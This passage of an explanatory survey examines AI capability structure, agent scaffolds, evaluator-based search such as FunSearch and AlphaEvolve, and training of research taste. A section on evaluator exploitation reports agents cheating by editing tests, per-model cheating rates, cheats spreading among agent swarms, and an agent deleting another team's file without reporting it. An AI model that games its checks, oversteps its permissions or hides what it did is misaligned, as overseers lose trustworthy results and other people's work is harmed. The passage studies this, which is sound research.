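Kearns also found that a standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, with 72% of the shared variation, while an analysis that took model size into account produced two large ones, with 41% and 36%. The second analysis also corrected for the way scores flatten out near 0% and 100%, and this correction seems to affect the number of factors more than size does. An analysis with the correction but no information about size also produced two large factors, with 41% and 37%.

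Even a perfect correction for date and size wouldn't rule out the contingent world. A company with more money and better engineers can pay to improve every skill, so its models will beat others of the same age and size at all of them. Epoch treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests the contingent world, although training on that data might improve other skills too.

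Epoch proposes testing a skill so unusual that no developer has worked on it. If one deep ability underlies performance across benchmarks, scores on this skill should still follow general capability. Such a test is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained, and because benchmarks on which the top models do badly attract more attention than others.

The study by Haznitrama and colleagues comes close to this proposal. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing visual patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their performance on 11 standard benchmarks. All ten models came out in 2025, so release dates can't explain much of this correlation, and the study is some of the better evidence for the deep world. However,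 scores for completing patterns shown as images were almost unrelated to general performance (0.09), though with only ten models this could be chance.

### What the scores leave out

None of these analyses includes a direct test of taste. They mostly use benchmarks with answer keys or automatic checks, because those are the easiest to run on hundreds of models. A single factor across such tests shows that models good at one kind of checkable task tend to be good at others, but leaves open whether they are also good at judging what no program can check.

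Agency is better covered, but agent benchmarks record whether a model finished the task, so a factor built from these scores mixes goal-directedness with ability.

Adding scores from the existing taste tests to the same tables would not settle much yet. TasteVal scores rise with general capability, but Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, so the two could be correlated only because newer models score higher on both. Taste-Bench's correlation with coding scores rests on very few models, and TASTE scores depend partly on luck because Baig and colleagues used so few pairs of proposals.

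Noise of this kind makes abilities look more separate than they are, whereas a shared trend makes them look more closely related. If only a fifth of the variation in taste scores is real, then even if taste depended entirely on reasoning, the scores' correlation with a perfect reasoning test would be only √0.2, or about 0.45. Someone who ignored the noise would conclude that taste was largely independent of reasoning.

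A better study would give reliable tests of all three abilities to models of similar size from the same few months. It would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and more if the tests are noisy. There are enough open models, but many are modified copies of one another and don't count as independent evidence.

Researchers could avoid the problem of common causes by training copies of one model on different skills and checking which other scores change, because every copy would have the same date, size and budget. In the deep world, practice at long agent tasks should also improve proofs and judgements of research proposals, whereas in the contingent world it should improve little besides agent tasks.

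Burnell and colleagues found a rough version of this in existing models. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). The models also differed in other ways, and a model trained to answer questions will naturally be worse at predicting ordinary text. Still, the results suggest that developers can improve some of a model's abilities without improving all of them.

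## Can prompts and scaffolds supply missing agency?

Training a model is expensive, so developers would save a lot of money if they could make an existing model more agentic by changing only its prompt or scaffold. Encouraging prompts did little to help the models in Everitt's block experiments. The case for scaffolds is stronger, because a model can't act at all without one.

### How the loop works

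Many scaffolds use a version of the loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues described in *ReAct* (2022). One of their tests was a text-based household game with tasks such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. A house can have more than 50 places to search, and some tasks take an expert more than 50 steps.

The software gives the model its goal and an observation, such as a list of the furniture in the room. The model writes a thought, perhaps that it should find the paper first and then look for a lamp on one of the desks, followed by an action, "go to coffee table 1". The software returns a list of what is on the table, adds all of this to a running record that serves as the model's memory, and runs the model again.

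At step *t*, the model receives the context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ), which contains every observation and action so far. An ordinary agent chooses its next action from a set *A* of moves in the game. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all possible text. A thought is an action from *L*. It doesn't change the game or produce an observation, but it is added to the context and can influence every later action.

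The loop also needs a way to end. When Yao and colleagues had the model answer questions using Wikipedia, it could end the loop by writing "finish" and its answer. If it hadn't finished within five or seven steps, depending on the test, the software could stop the attempt and switch to another method.

| Stage | What the software supplies | What the model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user's request | Subgoals |
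| Action | Tools, and the means to run them | A choice of tool and how to use it |
| Result | The tool's output | Noticing when something has failed |
| Memory | A record of earlier steps | Finding what matters in the record |
| Repeat | Another turn | A new approach if the last one failed |
| Stop | A limit on steps | Recognising when the work is done or hopeless |

### Where ReAct's gains came from

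Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google model trained to continue text, not to act. Without changing the model, they gave it a prompt containing a few example runs, written by people, that included thoughts as well as actions. With the best of six prompts, it completed 71% of a set of household tasks. When they deleted the thoughts from the examples, its best result was 45%, and it tended to lose track of what it had done. In one game, it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one.

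The model had the same tools, record and number of turns in both versions, so these were not enough by themselves. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that performance depended mainly on how closely the examples resembled the new task, and that changes as small as swapping in synonyms could hurt it. The paper therefore disputes the obvious explanation for the difference, which is that the written reasoning helped the model choose subgoals and keep track of them. If the paper is right, much of the apparent agency came from the people who wrote the examples, because the model was following their sequence of subgoals.

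Results from smaller versions of PaLM also suggest that the prompt had limited power, because these models needed training to use the ReAct loop well. On the Wikipedia questions, ReAct prompting was the worst of four methods for models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. After Yao and colleagues trained these models on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, ReAct became the best of the four. The trained 8-billion-parameter model did better than the 62-billion-parameter model did with any of the prompts.

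### AutoGPT and the limits of a loop

AutoGPT popularized the idea in March 2023. The game developer Toran Bruce Richards built it to run OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop with web search, files and a store of earlier results. The user typed a few goals, and on each turn the model wrote a plan, a criticism of the plan and a command for the software to execute. Users soon reported that it repeated the same searches, failed to keep track of what it had finished, and kept adding subtasks instead of completing the first ones. Yao and colleagues had already seen a milder form of this in ReAct, where the model sometimes got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

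A little arithmetic shows why the loop was not enough. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task. Without retries, it succeeds in 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of attempts. Now let the software offer one retry per step, which the model uses only if it notices its mistake. If it notices a fraction *d* of its mistakes, the chance of getting through each step is

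0.95 + 0.05 × *d* × 0.95

A model that detects 10% of its mistakes completes the task about 10% of the time, so the retries hardly help. With the same software, a model that detects 80% completes it about 55% of the time. A loop gives a model chances to recover, but their value depends on how well the model, or something else in the system, detects failure.

### The same model in different scaffolds

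Holding the model fixed and changing the scaffold is the natural way to separate their contributions. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, has tried this with time horizons, the length of task an agent can complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which set out how to measure time horizons, defines an agent as a model plus a scaffold, so a better scaffold could in principle lengthen the horizon.

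Companies put a lot of work into their own coding agents, and some people suspected that METR's plainer scaffolds made models look weak. To test this, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple ReAct loop and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can start helper agents to search files or plan. It also ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, one of METR's own scaffolds. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then executes only the highest-rated one.

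METR then resampled the results to see how often each scaffold did better. Two equally good scaffolds would each do better about half the time. Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, although the second favours Triframe. Quadrupling the number of tokens that Opus 4.5 could use in Claude Code barely changed its horizon.

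The transcripts contain failures that a scaffold might be expected to prevent. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan and realised only at the last step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach. METR suggests that the model may be averse to unticking items on a list. If so, the to-do lists that Claude Code encourages could make it harder to abandon a bad plan. In several runs of another task, Opus 4.5 ran a script that used most of its limited supply of queries, but forgot to print the answers.

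This comparison has gaps. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for coding, might do better in Codex than GPT-5 did, and METR thinks that prompts against giving up early could help both commercial agents moderately. Both products are also designed for people who check in during the work, which may be why GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering to do more when there was no user to reply. This design could also explain why a commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports a general consensus that OpenAI's models work best in Codex, since a scaffold can help a model work with a programmer but add nothing when the model works alone.

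Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, varied both the model and the scaffold. Their benchmark, AARRI-Bench, has 82 tasks from the daily work of a research intern, chosen because people find them easy and agents often get them wrong. The team tested 16 combinations, and three of the models ran in all three scaffolds:

| Model | Claude Code | Hermes Agent | Mini-SWE-Agent |
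|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2% | 64.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.3% | 61.4% | 59.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.1% | 58.1% | 56.8% |

For a given model, the best and worst scaffolds were 4.4 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models for a given scaffold were 8.0 points apart. The choice of model therefore seems to matter more, at least among these three.

Wang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that elaborate scaffolds can hold back the best models, because Opus 4.7 did best in Mini-SWE-Agent, the simplest of the three. But with that model, Mini-SWE-Agent led Claude Code by only five tasks, which could easily be luck. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 was also the only combination to solve one of the hardest tasks, reviewing a paper with fabricated data. The last digits of all the paper's experimental results were identical. The same model in Hermes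 Agent missed this, though it found many smaller faults.

The scaffolds had a clearer effect on how many steps the models took. Runs averaged eight or nine steps in Hermes Agent and about 15 or 16 in Mini-SWE-Agent, and one MiniMax-M2.7 run in Claude Code took 131. Yet MiniMax's scores in the three scaffolds were within two points of one another.

Thirteen of the tasks test independence, which includes disagreeing with a bad instruction and recognising a dead end. The scaffold seems to affect independence in some models but not others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed six of these tasks in Hermes Agent and ten in Mini-SWE-Agent, while Opus 4.7 passed ten and MiniMax passed nine in every scaffold. Almost all of the benchmark's tasks take less than ten minutes, so the results are weak evidence about whether a scaffold can keep an agent working towards its goal for days.

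### Teams of agents in formal mathematics

Scaffolds have made a larger difference when many agents share a long project. In August 2026 Anthropic set dozens of Claude agents to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating. According to Columbia DAPLab (2026), the agents also duplicated one another's work.

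The attempt succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform from the same laboratory. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it follows from. An agent can split a hard statement into parts, look up which parts are ready to prove, and search for results that others have proved. With this platform, the agents finished in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* stresses that the platform, not a better model, was the remedy.

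This is the best example of a scaffold supplying something essential, because a team needs a shared record and no agent can supply one just by reasoning well. METR's scaffolds already gave a single agent a record of its own work, so a better scaffold had less to add.

However, a better model can succeed with a simpler scaffold. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents using an early version of Fable 5.2 reproduced the proof without Prove2Me. One agent led 999 helpers, and they had ordinary programming tools and a shared database for claiming tasks, exchanging notes and logging finished work. The run took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first, and its proof was a seventh as long.

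The two runs are not a controlled comparison, because the second had a newer model, many more agents, and 47 smaller results that the first run had already proved. People also gave the agents the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and a list of 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were milestones on the way to the theorem. Choosing good milestones is a large part of planning a proof, so people had already done some of the hardest work of dividing the problem.

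Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, worked on an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and that the agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents started from a blueprint that Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

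| Project | Who set the goal | Who divided the work | What checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first run | People, in one line of Lean | Agents, with occasional human advice on priorities | Lean, and agents who checked one another's statements |
| Fermat, second run | People | People chose 60 statements, and the lead agent divided them further | Lean and a grader |
| Finite simple groups | People | People supplied a blueprint and directed the agents | Lean |

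The agents relied most on help at the start and end of the process. People chose the theorem each time, and Lean caught the errors. If every error is detected (*d* = 1 in the arithmetic above), one retry per step raises the chance of completing 50 steps from 8% to about 88%. An agent writing in Lean can retry as often as its budget allows. Few other kinds of work have a checker this good, so these projects are weak evidence that similar teams could run a business or a research programme.

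Agents have taken over the middle of the process more than any other part. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a researcher using Claude Code for formal proofs found that it could complete many complex steps alone but still needed a human "project manager". In the second Fermat run, an agent managed 999 others, which the fixed hierarchy probably made easier. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work well together when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and results, but struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers.

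Even the lead agent had help with persistence. The software sent it 19 reminders, about one every 90 minutes, giving the time remaining and encouraging it to keep going. A second run without the reminders would show whether it needed them. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section for users who find that the model ends its turn before the work is done, so stopping early is still a familiar problem with it.

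### Do scaffolds create agency or bring it out?

If scaffolds create agency, any good enough reasoner should become an agent when placed in one. This prediction fits the earlier derivation, in which a few lines of code turn a predictor into something that buys train tickets. It also fits the ReAct result, in which PaLM completed most of its household tasks without any training in them.

Alternatively, scaffolds may mostly bring out or extend habits that training has already put into the model. The small PaLM models needed training before the loop helped them. AutoGPT had tools, memory and unlimited turns in 2023, and much the same loop now supports days of work with newer models. In the two comparisons, METR also found that a more elaborate scaffold added little once the model had a basic one.

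This evidence favours the first view for memory and coordination, and the second for recovering from failure and knowing when to stop. Software can keep a perfect record for a thousand agents, and it can make a model continue by running it again or sending it a reminder. It has been much less successful at making a model drop a bad plan. A person wrote the goal every time, so none of these scaffolds gave the system goals of its own.

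However, newer models have had more training on long tasks and also reason better, and most comparisons over time don't separate these changes. Either could explain why newer models do well in a loop where GPT-4 failed. To find out which one does, researchers could take two models that score equally well on short problems, only one of which has been trained on long tasks, and run both in the same scaffold. If the model without that training gave up early or repeated itself much more often, it would be missing a disposition that the scaffold can't provide.

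The answer matters for proposals such as the Scientist AI, which would keep a powerful predictor free of goals. If a loop can bring out only what training has put there, wrapping such a predictor in software would produce a poor agent. PaLM's success in the household game is a reason to doubt this. PaLM was a weak reasoner by current standards, and a much stronger one with no training as an agent might get much further in the same loop.

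## Can an outside evaluator stand in for missing taste?

A scaffold can give a model more attempts, but the system still needs a way to select which ones to keep. Lean did much of this filtering in the formal mathematics projects. A model with plenty of ideas and poor judgement might therefore do excellent work if an outside evaluator, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a second model, picks out its good ideas.

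### Propose, score, keep the best

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, was an early demonstration. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it to look for large *cap sets*. In a grid with three positions in every dimension, a cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line, where lines can wrap around the edges. The largest cap set in the two-dimensional grid has four of its nine points, but nobody knew how large a cap set could be in eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points.

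The researchers wrote a program that builds a cap set one point at a time, always adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. A language model writes the function that sets the priorities. FunSearch puts two earlier versions of this function into the prompt, with the better one last, and the model writes a new version. An evaluator runs it and counts the points in the resulting set. FunSearch discards versions that crash or take too long, stores the rest with their scores, and favours high-scoring ones when it builds the next prompt. It also keeps several separate populations of versions, so that an early high-scoring one can't dominate the whole search. Every four hours, it restarts the worse half of the populations from the best versions in the other half.

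The search used about a million samples from the model. It found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, although only 4 of 140 runs found one that size. Romera-Paredes and colleagues see the model as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas", and their results didn't depend much on which model they used. Almost all the judgement came from the evaluator and the people who set up the search.

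AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor, uses the same cycle on a larger scale. Its applications include scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits, according to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, reproduce a comparison of the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
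| What the model rewrites | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Effect of a larger model | No benefit | Better results |

AlphaEvolve was tested on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. It was usually set up to write programs that search for solutions, instead of writing the solutions directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution found so far, so one slow call to the model could start a search through millions of candidates.

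Selection by an outside evaluator can't help if the model never produces a good idea. On an easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to use a weaker model, which needed about twice as many calls as a stronger one but cost 15 to 30 times less per token. On a harder problem, the weaker model never produced the most elaborate constructions.

### What a proof checker guarantees

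The number of points in a cap set is a useful score because it shows small improvements. Opening a lock with ten dials can take ten billion tries if the only feedback is whether it opens, but at most 100 if each dial clicks at the right digit.

Lean's error messages show where a step went wrong, but they don't score how close a failed proof came. This is why Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope. Later teams partly solved the problem by splitting a theorem into many small statements, as Anthropic's agents did with Fermat's Last Theorem, so that each proved statement showed progress.

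When Lean accepts a proof, every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions and a few axioms, so a model can guess wildly with almost no risk that a wrong proof gets through. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not be the intended theorem, and Lean can't show whether the statement was worth proving. For example, it will accept a proof that 7,919 + 104,729 = 112,648, which is true but uninteresting.

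FunSearch's evaluator had a similar limitation. The researchers also wanted to know how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of dimensions rises. The best proven lower bound on this growth rate was 2.2180, and FunSearch raised it to 2.2184. When the researchers read the winning program, they noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They then searched only for sets with this symmetry, which raised the bound to 2.2202. The evaluator didn't score whether features of the code were interesting, and more than four-fifths of the improvement came after people recognised that this one was.

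Other AI systems can do some of this follow-up work. In one case, AlphaEvolve found a general construction for a problem that people had supplied. Deep Think then proved that the construction worked, and AlphaProof wrote the proof in Lean.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect judge

Most evaluators make more mistakes than Lean. Suppose 5% of a model's ideas are good, and a judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 50 are good and 950 are bad, so the judge accepts 45 good ideas and 95 bad ones. Only 45 of the 140 accepted ideas, or about 32%, are good, even though the judge is right about nine ideas in ten. In general,

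share of accepted ideas that are good = *ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*)

where *g* is the share of all ideas that are good, *a* is the share of good ideas that the judge accepts, and *b* is the share of bad ideas that it accepts. Reducing *b* makes a large difference:

| Bad ideas the judge accepts | Good ideas accepted per 1,000 | Bad ideas accepted per 1,000 | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
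| 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 0.95 | 98% |

The number of ideas doesn't appear in the formula, so generating more of them doesn't change the share of accepted ideas that are good. With 10,000 ideas, the judge that accepts 10% of bad ones would accept 450 good ideas and 950 bad ones, and the share would still be 32%. A bigger search finds more good ideas but lets through proportionally more bad ones. This hardly matters if a quick test can sort them afterwards, but it matters a lot if each accepted idea will take a research team four months.

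A better source of ideas also helps. If half the ideas were good to begin with, 90% of those the same judge accepted would be good. A second judge helps if its mistakes are independent of the first judge's. Requiring both judges to accept an idea would raise the share of accepted ideas that are good from 32% to 81%. Asking one judge twice is less useful because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes, which may be why voting barely helped when models checked olympiad proofs.

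Language models are still much less strict than the strictest judge in the table. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the university-level proofs that experts had rejected. If only 5% of candidates were good, and a judge with that error rate screened them, at most 12% of the ones it accepted would be good.

### Handing decisions to a separate model

An agent also has to make judgements before it has a finished result to score, such as whether it has enough information or should change its plan. Several teams have tried giving these decisions to Jev, a specialised model that picks from a list of options or returns a probability instead of writing text. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies ten kinds of decision that a separate model could take over. It tests some of them on document questions, spreadsheet editing and the household game from the ReAct experiments, with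 six "host" models doing the rest of the work.

Jev helped a weak host a great deal in the household game. GPT-5.4 mini completed 80% of the 134 tasks by itself, 90% when Jev chose where to search, and 97% when Jev also chose what to do with an object the agent was holding. Without Jev, it sometimes picked up the right object and then put it down again, or tried to clean it before reaching a sink. The other five hosts completed at least 97% of the tasks by themselves, so Jev could add little.

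The decisions also affected one another. When Jev made only the decisions about held objects, GPT-5.4 mini's score fell slightly, to 78%, but the same change helped when Jev also controlled the search. Letting Jev decide whether to pick up an object, in addition to controlling the search, reduced the score from 90% to 82%. In one run, the agent reached the right desk, but Jev repeatedly chose not to take the alarm clock on it.

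On spreadsheet tasks, Wu and colleagues had Jev check the finished work, and the host had to revise anything that failed. They also had each host check its own work in the same way, which separates the effect of Jev's judgement from the effect of adding a check.

| Host | No added check | Host checks | Jev checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.0% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.9% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
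| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.3% | 83.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86.1% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.9% | 83.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 89.3% | 87.1% | 84.6% |

Most of GPT-5.4 mini's gain came from having a check at all, and every stronger host did worse with either kind of check. This is probably partly because stronger hosts make fewer mistakes for a check to fix. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, gets about 88% of the tasks right by itself, so a check can fix at most 12% of them but can spoil the other 88%. In one task, Jev rejected a correct spreadsheet because some cells were blank, as they were supposed to be. The host then filled them with "Keep", and the answer failed.

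The results on the document questions are another reason to be cautious about crediting the judge. GPT-5.4 mini answered 20 of 133 correctly with the basic procedure and 28 when it could recalculate its answer with code. Adding a check raised the total to 29, whether Jev or GPT-5.4 mini did the checking.

These tasks all have right answers, so they test practical decisions more than taste. In *Decision-Centric Research*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to train a separate model for research decisions, including whether the evidence is sufficient, what to do next, and whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon a line of work. Their benchmark has 2,000 cases in four fields. Each case describes the state of a project, including its hypotheses, experiments and evidence, and lists options.

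The trained model has 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On 500 cases from a field it had not seen in training, it chose correctly 89.4% of the time, compared with 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger general model. On whether to continue or change direction, the trained model scored 97% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

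Zeng and colleagues generated both the cases and the correct answers with programmed rules, so the small model's result may not show research taste. The small model had learned from hundreds of examples of those rules, while DeepSeek had to answer without those examples. Other judges might also choose differently from the rules. On 60 cases from an earlier version with three kinds of decision, a model that couldn't see the answers matched them 15 times (25%), compared with 23% expected from random choices. The small model learned to apply the rules accurately, but no one has tested whether following them leads to better research.

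Even so, a separate decision model can be useful because it gives a probability for every option. Zeng and colleagues used these probabilities to produce short lists of plausible answers, which averaged 1.5 options and contained the labelled answer 97% of the time. An agent could act when the list has one option and ask a person when it has several.

### When the model exploits the evaluator

The arithmetic above treats the evaluator's mistakes as constant, but a strong reasoner can look for them. If a coding agent can edit the tests that grade its program, changing the tests may be easier than fixing the program. This is called reward hacking, and the evaluator records it as success.

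The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. Some of the rates below come from *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site East Money. The rate for Claude Opus 5 comes from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
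| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The rates are uncertain, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but that uncertainty is much too small to explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

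Some of the models that reason best cheat least, so the ability to find a loophole is separate from the tendency to use it. That tendency seems to depend on how developers train a model. But when a more capable model does cheat, it can find loopholes that the evaluator's designer missed. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that cheating may become a larger threat to evaluations for this reason.

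Even a low rate of cheating can spoil a large search. Suppose an agent cheats in 0.8% of its runs, and the evaluator gives every cheating run the highest score. The chance that 100 independent runs include at least one cheating run is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%, and with 1,000 runs at least one is almost certain. Someone who keeps only the top-scoring run will then probably keep a cheating one. Adding candidates can therefore make the final choice worse when the search favours whatever best exploits the evaluator, although it doesn't change the share of good ideas when the evaluator only accepts or rejects each candidate.

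FunSearch's cycle could make this worse, because it shows the model earlier high-scoring programs to build on. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied a similar situation in experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A system that stores failed attempts for later agents to read may therefore need to remove cheats from the record as well as reject them.

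Cheating also makes it harder to measure what models can do. The UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, all five models tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in about 14% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

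A second evaluator added to catch cheats can miss them too, whether it is a person or a model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on either by planting known loopholes in its tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes, but it misses cheats that use any others.

### What the evaluator's designer has to supply

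An evaluator can best replace taste where ideas are quick to try and success is easy to define. FunSearch could run all of its candidate functions, so nobody had to predict which would work. Nobody can try every research proposal when each takes months to carry out, so the taste of the model or person choosing among them matters. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, which may mean that better models already supply some of this taste, though AlphaEvolve also gives its models more context and feedback.

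Whoever designs the evaluator supplies the rest of the judgement. That person chooses the problem, decides what counts as better, and tries to close loopholes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), for instance, describes a programmer supplying expert instructions, starting code and a scoring program before AlphaEvolve begins.

The work of setting up an evaluator varies a great deal. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a mathematical problem, where the question often specifies what to maximise. They still found the choice of evaluator strongly affected the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out what they wanted, as well as the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

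A model could try to design its own evaluator, as Claude Opus 5 did when TasteVal hid the score. Opus 5 seemed to do worse than when it could see the score, which hints that designing a good evaluator requires some of the taste the evaluator is supposed to replace.

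## Can taste be trained separately from reasoning?

A good way to test whether taste and reasoning are separate is to train a copy of a model on examples of good and bad judgement, then compare it with the original. If the copy judges better but solves mathematics problems no better, better reasoning probably didn't cause the improvement. A weak reasoner learning to judge better than a strong one would also suggest that the two are separate.

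However, a trained model may have learned only the habits of whoever supplied the labels, so the source of the labels matters a lot.

### Learning from citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses citations to compare papers. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, the researchers made 720,341 pairs, matched by subfield and date. One paper in each pair needed at least eight more citations than the other, and the difference had to be at least 30% of the higher count. A paper with 20 citations could be paired with one that had 12, but not with one that had 15.

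The judge is an ordinary language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The test used 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps. A pair counted as correct only if the judge chose the right paper with the two shown in either order, so random guessing would score 25%.

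| Model | Citation test before training | Citation test after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1% | 77.3% | 78.6% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7% | 82.7% | 79.1% | 79.5% |

Scores on four other general tests changed by at most 1.5 points. Some of those tests couldn't have shown much, since both models already scored above 93% on school arithmetic and the smaller one was close to guessing on graduate-level science. The mathematics scores could have risen or fallen but barely changed. This is good evidence that one kind of judgement can improve while reasoning stays the same.

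The trained models also compare well with stronger reasoners. Qwen3-30B scored 82.7% against GPT-5.4's 81.6%, but that lead is only 11 pairs and could be luck. The 4-billion-parameter judge clearly beat DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger reasoning model that scored 68.7%. DeepSeek would easily beat the judge on hard mathematics, so this is a double dissociation, although the judge's advantage might just come from practice at this task.

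Some of the largest gains have little to do with taste. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but it must have started so low because it usually chose between papers by their order or failed to give a usable answer.

### Do citations reward quality or fashion?

A paper can collect citations because its authors are famous or its topic is popular. The judge is not given the authors' names, but it might infer a well-known laboratory from the subject matter. The researchers therefore built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and the same three months. In another 245 pairs, the titles and abstracts were unusually similar in meaning. Both Qwen3 judges still improved by 8 to 12 points on these sets. They improved by 11 to 16 points on papers from 2025, which came after the training period.

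These controls make the simplest shortcuts unlikely, but one of two papers on the same topic by the same professor can still be more fashionable than the other. The judges also got better at predicting which papers attract more attention online, which fashion would explain at least as well as taste.

Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, are better evidence, because reviewers assess a submission before most of its citations exist. The smaller judge's accuracy at predicting which of two submissions reviewers preferred rose from 65.3% to 79.4%. But the test used only the top and bottom tenth of submissions each year, and the paired scores typically differed by about six points on a ten-point scale. The result therefore shows that the judge can tell high-scoring submissions from low-scoring ones, which is much easier than choosing between submissions with similar scores.

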